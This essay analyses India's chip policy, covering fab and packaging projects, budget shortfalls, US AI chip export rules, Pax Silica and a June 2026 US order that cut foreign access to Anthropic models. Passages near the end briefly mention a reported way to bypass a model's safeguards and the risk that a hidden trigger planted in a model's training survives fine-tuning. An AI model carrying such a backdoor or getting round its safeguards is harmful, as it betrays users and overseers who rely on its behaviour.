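The programme has moved fastest in packaging. By July 2026 the government had approved 12 projects with a combined investment of more than ₹1,64,000 crore: one silicon fab, one silicon carbide fab, one display fab and nine packaging plants. Micron began commercial production in February, Kaynes in March and CG Semi in July, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Cabinet briefing* (2026). All three run packaging plants in Gujarat. Five units were in commercial production by mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world* (2026).

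Dholera is further behind. Gupta and Kabra give December 2026 as the target for its first output, but the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in September that he expected the first wafer in 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026). The fab will reportedly start at 90 nanometres instead of the 28 nanometres Tata had advertised, according to Hsiao's *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm* (2026). Starting with an older process may be prudent for a company that has never run a fab, but it postpones the more valuable chips.

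The government has spent much less than it has announced. It spent ₹681 crore on the chip programme in 2023–24, less than half of what it had allotted, according to StartupTalky's *A House Subcommittee Criticises the IT Ministry for not Using Funds*. PRS Legislative Research, which analyses the work of India's parliament, gives figures of ₹638 crore for the following year and a revised estimate of ₹4,300 crore for 2025–26. The three years total about ₹5,600 crore, or 7 per cent of the Semicon 1.0 outlay. The government had originally budgeted ₹7,000 crore for 2025–26. In the Taipei Times, the Indian journalist Mukesh Kaushik, drawing on a March 2026 report by a parliamentary committee, attributes the cut to companies being slow to meet the conditions for payment, which include legal agreements, regulatory clearances and technical benchmarks.

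The government has spent little on chip factories so far, partly because companies have to meet conditions before they are paid. It has therefore not yet wasted the enormous sums that Aiyar feared. But the delays support Kotasthane's worry about administrative capacity, and most of the spending on Dholera is probably still to come. The government has budgeted ₹8,000 crore for 2026–27.

Design has received very little money, even though India is strongest there and Aiyar and Kotasthane both want to encourage it. The Design Linked Incentive was meant to support 100 start-ups, but by July 2026 the government had approved funding for only 24 projects. Each can receive at most ₹15 crore before making any sales, for a total of ₹360 crore, less than 1 per cent of the maximum central payment for Dholera. Another part of the scheme did better, giving 105 companies access to design software. Fifteen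 of the start-ups with government funding had also raised venture capital. According to the PMIndia announcement, the companies were still at various stages of design and development, so it is too early to judge them by their products.

Semicon 2.0 is meant to correct this imbalance, but manufacturers can apply first. In November the India Semiconductor Mission opened an online application portal and invited proposals for equipment and materials, fabs and packaging, though not yet for design.

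### The risk of a glut in mature chips

Even if Tata opens the fab on time, it may struggle to sell the output. In his December 2025 slides, Kotasthane counts 107 fabs that companies worldwide plan to open by 2030, 91 of them already in progress. He thinks mature nodes are highly likely to face overcapacity and a "China shock", a flood of cheap Chinese chips, because governments are building fabs for national security rather than to meet demand. The Dholera fab will make power-management chips, display drivers and logic chips at 28 to 110 nanometres, so it will compete in this market.

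A glut would strengthen Aiyar's economic argument, since India could buy mature chips cheaply while other governments paid for the factories. It would do less for India's security if most of the cheap chips came from China.

Kotasthane's first proposed remedy is to find anchor customers, companies that commit to buying a large share of a fab's output. The second is trusted-foundry accreditation, an official certificate that a fab is secure enough to make sensitive chips. Accreditation would give defence and telecoms buyers a reason to choose an Indian fab over a cheaper Chinese one. But those buyers are unlikely to need anything close to 50,000 wafers a month, so most anchor customers would have to be commercial companies, such as phone, car and screen makers.

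These companies may be hard to win over. Kotasthane observes that Indian electronics manufacturers prefer established foreign suppliers because their chips have proved reliable, and he criticises Semicon 2.0 for subsidising the supply of Indian-designed chips without addressing demand. NITI Aayog includes "demand creation and market anchoring" in its recommendations. The government could force manufacturers to buy Indian chips, but that would raise their costs and make their products harder to export. It would do better to help Tata sign long-term contracts before the fab opens, while customers still have time to design their products around its process. Without such contracts, Dholera could become what Aiyar warned of in 2022, a white elephant that needs an expensive rescue.

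## Access to AI chips and dependence on the United States

India buys most of its advanced AI processors from American companies, mainly Nvidia, so its supply depends on American export rules. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the broadest of these rules, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It let eighteen trusted allies buy freely, barred sales to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia, and limited sales to most other countries, including India.

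In the Takshashila commentary *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000…*, Sahu and Rao (2025) explained that the rule's limit of 50,000 advanced chips for India up to 2027 applied to only one of several routes for obtaining them. The main routes are below, with each limit given in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Route | Limit |
|---|---|
| Licences for individual shipments | 50,000 for the whole country until 2027, or 100,000 if India reached an agreement with Washington |
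| Authorised data centre operators | For each company, 100,000 by 2025, 270,000 by 2026 and 320,000 by 2027 |
| Small orders, with no licence | 1,700 a year for each company |

The limits for authorised operators were generous, given that the government's IndiaAI Mission then planned to install only 10,000 to 18,000 chips. But an operator had to meet American security standards and remove Chinese suppliers from its supply chain, and Sahu and Rao thought the US government would also want assurances from the Indian government. Without authorised operators, India could have run short fairly soon. According to *Build, Not Buy* (Bhandari 2026), the IndiaAI Mission had about 38,000 chips by late 2025. If each were as powerful as an H100, they would have used up about three-quarters of the 50,000-chip limit.

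The rule limited total processing power, which depends on how many operations a chip can perform per second and the length in bits of the numbers it processes. A faster chip used up more of the allowance, so an operator could not get around the cap by buying newer models. Sahu and Rao put the processing power of Nvidia's newer B200 at about 2.2 times that of the H100. At that ratio, an operator allowed 100,000 H100s could instead install roughly 45,500 B200s. Sahu and Rao give 43,500, which implies a ratio closer to 2.3.

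Another Takshashila commentary, *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*, concluded that India could have bought all the chips it wanted for the next few years under the framework. It still welcomed the repeal, partly because foreign companies might have moved work and skilled people to countries without limits. It also reported Kotasthane's objection, based on a principle of the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, that a government needs a separate policy instrument for each of its targets. Washington was using export controls to keep its lead in AI, reduce security risks, let American companies sell abroad and pursue its foreign policy. These goals conflict because a cap low enough to protect the American lead would reduce Nvidia's sales and annoy friendly governments, and raising it enough to please them would leave very little protection.

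The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and stopped enforcing it two days before companies had to comply. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect because the Commerce Department had not completed the rescission. The department had also drafted a rule requiring American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, but had withdrawn it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). India could still buy chips, but the unsettled rules made it much harder to plan a data centre that would need new chips for years.

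### Kotasthane on Nvidia's sales to China

American restrictions on chip sales to China also affect India. Kotasthane (2026) examines them from India's point of view in *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (GPUs, or graphics processing units, do most of the computing for AI.) The United States first restricted sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China in October 2022. By January 2026, after several reversals, it was willing to let approved Chinese customers buy the powerful H200, with a 25 per cent surcharge paid to the US government.

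Kotasthane argues that the controls slowed China's chipmaking but did not stop its AI. SMIC, China's leading foundry, could not buy the most advanced lithography machines and was stuck at 7 nanometres, while TSMC had moved to 3 nanometres and beyond. He thinks this gained the United States two or three years. Yet Chinese companies such as DeepSeek built competitive models. Some used China's abundant energy to run large numbers of weaker chips, and they developed more efficient designs, including models that activate only some of their parts for each task. He concludes that denying a country chips no longer stops it from developing AI, although he allows that restricting lithography machines may still make some sense.

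Kotasthane then assesses India's position in the five layers of AI listed by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. India is strong in applications because its software services companies are good at fitting technology to customers' needs. It designs chips but owns few of the designs, and its data centres have only about 1.5 gigawatts of capacity, at most roughly a tenth of China's. Kotasthane calls India a "consumer-integrator", a country that combines other people's chips and models into useful services. Such a country does best when several suppliers compete for its business.

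China can be one of those suppliers, even though security concerns will keep India from using Huawei's AI chips. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run on other companies' hardware. Kotasthane therefore wants India to stay out of any coalition that would restrict such releases.

The brief ends its analysis with two feedback loops. In one, Nvidia sells to China, and Chinese developers build their AI on its chips and CUDA software. The revenue pays for research, which keeps Nvidia's chips ahead and supports further sales. In the other, Washington restricts sales, so Chinese companies work harder on substitutes. As they run more AI on Chinese chips, they have more reason to improve those chips, and the process continues even if Washington lifts the restrictions. This second loop also reduces Nvidia's revenue, which weakens the first.

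Kotasthane argues that India gets open Chinese models in either case, but that the condition of Nvidia, its main chip supplier, differs. He expects a prosperous Nvidia to have more commercial reasons to offer India reliable terms than a weakened one would.

### Would India gain from those sales?

Kotasthane also writes that successful denial would leave India more dependent on one supplier, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that India gets Chinese models on either path. Both claims can be true only if "successful" means that the controls cripple Chinese AI. His loops leave out that outcome because he thinks the policy has already failed. But if it has failed, the controls do not threaten India's supply of models, and his case for selling to China depends on what the sales do for Nvidia.

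That part of the case is weak. The brief does not give the share of Nvidia's revenue that comes from China. It reports a $5.5 billion writedown on unsold chips in 2025, but it also describes Nvidia as a company that competitors have been unable to displace after more than three years of controls. Even permitted sales are capped, since the January 2026 rule limits shipments of a product to China to half of those to American customers (Federal Register 2026).

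A richer Nvidia still could not sell India chips that Washington had refused to license. Selling to China would also keep more developers on CUDA, strengthening the dependence that Kotasthane wants India to reduce. Competition for Nvidia is more likely to come from the Chinese substitutes, which could push down Nvidia's prices elsewhere even if India never bought one.

It is also too early to say that chip denial has failed, because Chinese companies were never fully cut off. Sahu and Rao write that DeepSeek reportedly used the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to train its R1 model. Other companies obtained computing power through Southeast Asia, which the American analyst Ryan Fedasiuk called a key route in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026). In November the Commerce Department moved to close that route. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to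 place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that the new rule requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and makes data centres check whether their customers belong to companies from embargoed countries. If Chinese models now fall further behind, chips mattered more than Kotasthane allows.

Open-weight models currently trail the best American models by some months. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the leading open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. That delay matters little to an Indian company automating a bank's paperwork, which supports Kotasthane's view that these models are useful to India.

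Restricting chip exports may matter a great deal for security. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, compares selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. His case for restriction is strongest where AI has dangerous abilities, because even a short lead gives defenders time to prepare. In 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was good at cyberattacks, while American companies patched their software.

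Kotasthane replies that other companies will soon match Mythos, that the United States also carries out cyberattacks, and that unpatched software endangers every country regardless of who trained the model. He is right about the need for better defences, but a temporary lead can still be worth having if defenders use the time. India gets that benefit only if its organisations have early access, and at first they did not. Bhandari counts roughly 40 organisations with access to Mythos in April 2026, all American except the UK's AI safety institute. Amodei and Huang both have a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese models and Nvidia wants Chinese customers.

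Kotasthane's loops also leave out the Chinese government, which could itself restrict the models. In July 2026 Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The limits could cover open models, but might apply only to future ones and might never take effect (*China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models*, 2026). Webster finds in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. India could keep using any model it had already downloaded, but it would still need chips to run it and would gradually fall behind without new models.

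### Pax Silica and the June 2026 controls

To make the supply of chips more reliable, Kotasthane wants India to negotiate guaranteed computing capacity and predictable access to models through Pax Silica, which covers areas from minerals and energy to data centres and AI models. Bhandari (2026) recounts in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that the United States launched it without India in December 2025 and invited India in January, and that India signed on the last day of its AI summit in February.

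In January, Kotasthane and Tannmay Kumarr Baid argued in India's World (*Inside the Tent*) that Pax Silica could not really exclude India, because so much of the thinking behind the chips happens there. When India later joined, Kotasthane said that membership "could help" Indian companies get preferential access to computing power and models (*India Formally Joins the Pax Silica*, 2026). He was more cautious in an April interview, saying that the plans were heavy on vague announcements and noting that Taiwan was absent (*Investigating the Potential of Pax Silica*, 2026). In his brief on Nvidia, he adds that membership guarantees no particular volume or price.

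India's engineers give it less bargaining power than Kotasthane and Baid suggest. Many of them work for American companies, so New Delhi could not withdraw their labour without hurting its own industry. Kotasthane himself warns that the countries where companies register chip designs can restrict Indian firms in a crisis. Desai, in *India must remain strategically autonomous in the Pax Silica framework*, likewise sees asymmetries built into the arrangement. Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration before India did, but the November rule still made it subject to the new licences. India escaped them, probably because Washington chose the five countries for their higher risk of diversion. Preventing Indian companies from passing chips on to China or Russia may therefore protect India's access better than membership does.

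Pai has discussed the reliability of the United States more generally. The policy brief he co-wrote in January 2026 proposes keeping the United States out of India's new technology blocs while they are being formed, whereas Kotasthane wants India to bargain inside an American-led bloc.

Events in June 2026 tested how much India could rely on such a partner. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to switch both off for every customer to comply. It believed officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but disagreed that the problem justified a recall.

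Two weeks later the government let Mythos 5 return for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune 2026), and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5 (Axios 2026, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*). It also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

The order did not exempt India, which had joined Pax Silica four months earlier. Jaishankar and Bean write in *Overcoming Hurdles in U.S.-India AI Infrastructure Cooperation* that India had also just become one of the first countries with wider access to Mythos. Close American allies lost access too, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. But the order showed that Washington could cut off a model within hours, which is a serious risk for a country that makes its money by building services on other people's AI. Tata Consultancy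 Services, for example, is giving Claude to 50,000 employees and building products with it for banks and hospitals.

Many Indians concluded that the country should build its own AI. Abhay Karandikar, a member of NITI Aayog, said the episode reinforced the need for technological self-reliance, though he admitted that India lacked its own chips and platforms (PSU Watch, *US AI export controls wake up call for India to be self-reliant*). Others proposed a fund of ₹500 billion a year or greater use of open and Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. Each year, the fund would spend almost five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget of ₹10,372 crore.

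Bhandari wants India to build more selectively. He thinks its AI strategy assumes that foreign chips and models will always be available, and he wants India to make something other AI powers need. One of his suggestions is interposers, which connect several chips inside an advanced package. Fabs can make them at 65 nanometres, and most American export controls apply to other parts of the industry. Making them would give India some bargaining power without a frontier model or a leading-edge fab, although it would take years and other countries could make them too.

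An Indian model would have kept working in June, but so would a downloaded Chinese or American one, at far lower cost. The episode therefore supports Kotasthane's advice to use models from several sources more than it supports building everything in India. It also makes his hopes for Pax Silica less plausible, unless India can get guarantees that bind Washington even when the United States has a security concern of its own.

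### Open software and Indian models

Kotasthane also wants India to reduce its dependence on CUDA. Most Indian AI engineers know it, and moving their work to another company's chips is expensive. In his and Manchi's terms, India has supply access to CUDA but very little capability ownership. He recommends that the IndiaAI Mission fund open-source middleware, software that sits between the tools developers use and the chip underneath. Developers could then write a program once, and the middleware would translate it for whichever chip was available. India could contribute to existing projects of this kind, such as Apache's TVM and Microsoft's ONNX Runtime, for much less than the price of a fab.

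Business Today (2026) reports that Nvidia supplies most of the IndiaAI Mission's chips. Middleware would help if Nvidia raised its prices or ran short of chips. It would do much less if Washington restricted exports, because the main alternatives, from companies such as AMD and Google, are also American. India would also need a non-American chip to switch to before middleware could free it from American rules.

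Designing an AI chip in India would be easier with open tools. Besides RISC-V, Kotasthane favours OpenROAD, a project to make open-source chip design software. Another obstacle is the process design kit, the files in which a foundry sets out its manufacturing process and the rules a design must follow. Foundries charge heavily for these kits and keep them secret. Takshashila Institution's *The Imperative of Open-sourcing Chip Manufacturing Processes* recommends that India's research fabs, including those at the Indian Institute of Science and IIT Bombay, publish theirs, as the American foundry SkyWater did for its 130-nanometre process in 2020. Students and start-ups could then practise designing chips that a fab can make. But an AI processor to rival Nvidia's needs a leading-edge process, so for now open kits would help train engineers but would not replace imported chips.

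Kotasthane accepts the case for Indian control of AI in defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure. He rules out Chinese models for these uses because nobody can fully check what went into their training, and a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour can survive later adjustment. He would instead adapt reliable open models on computers that India controls, and use Indian models such as Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, which the company trained from scratch on IndiaAI Mission hardware. The best open models are Chinese, so India would have to accept weaker ones for its most sensitive work.

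That is probably worth accepting, and it does not require India to make its own chips first. The United States can refuse to sell India more processors, but those already in Indian data centres will keep running. India could therefore set aside enough of its existing chips for essential military and government systems, and buy spares while it can.
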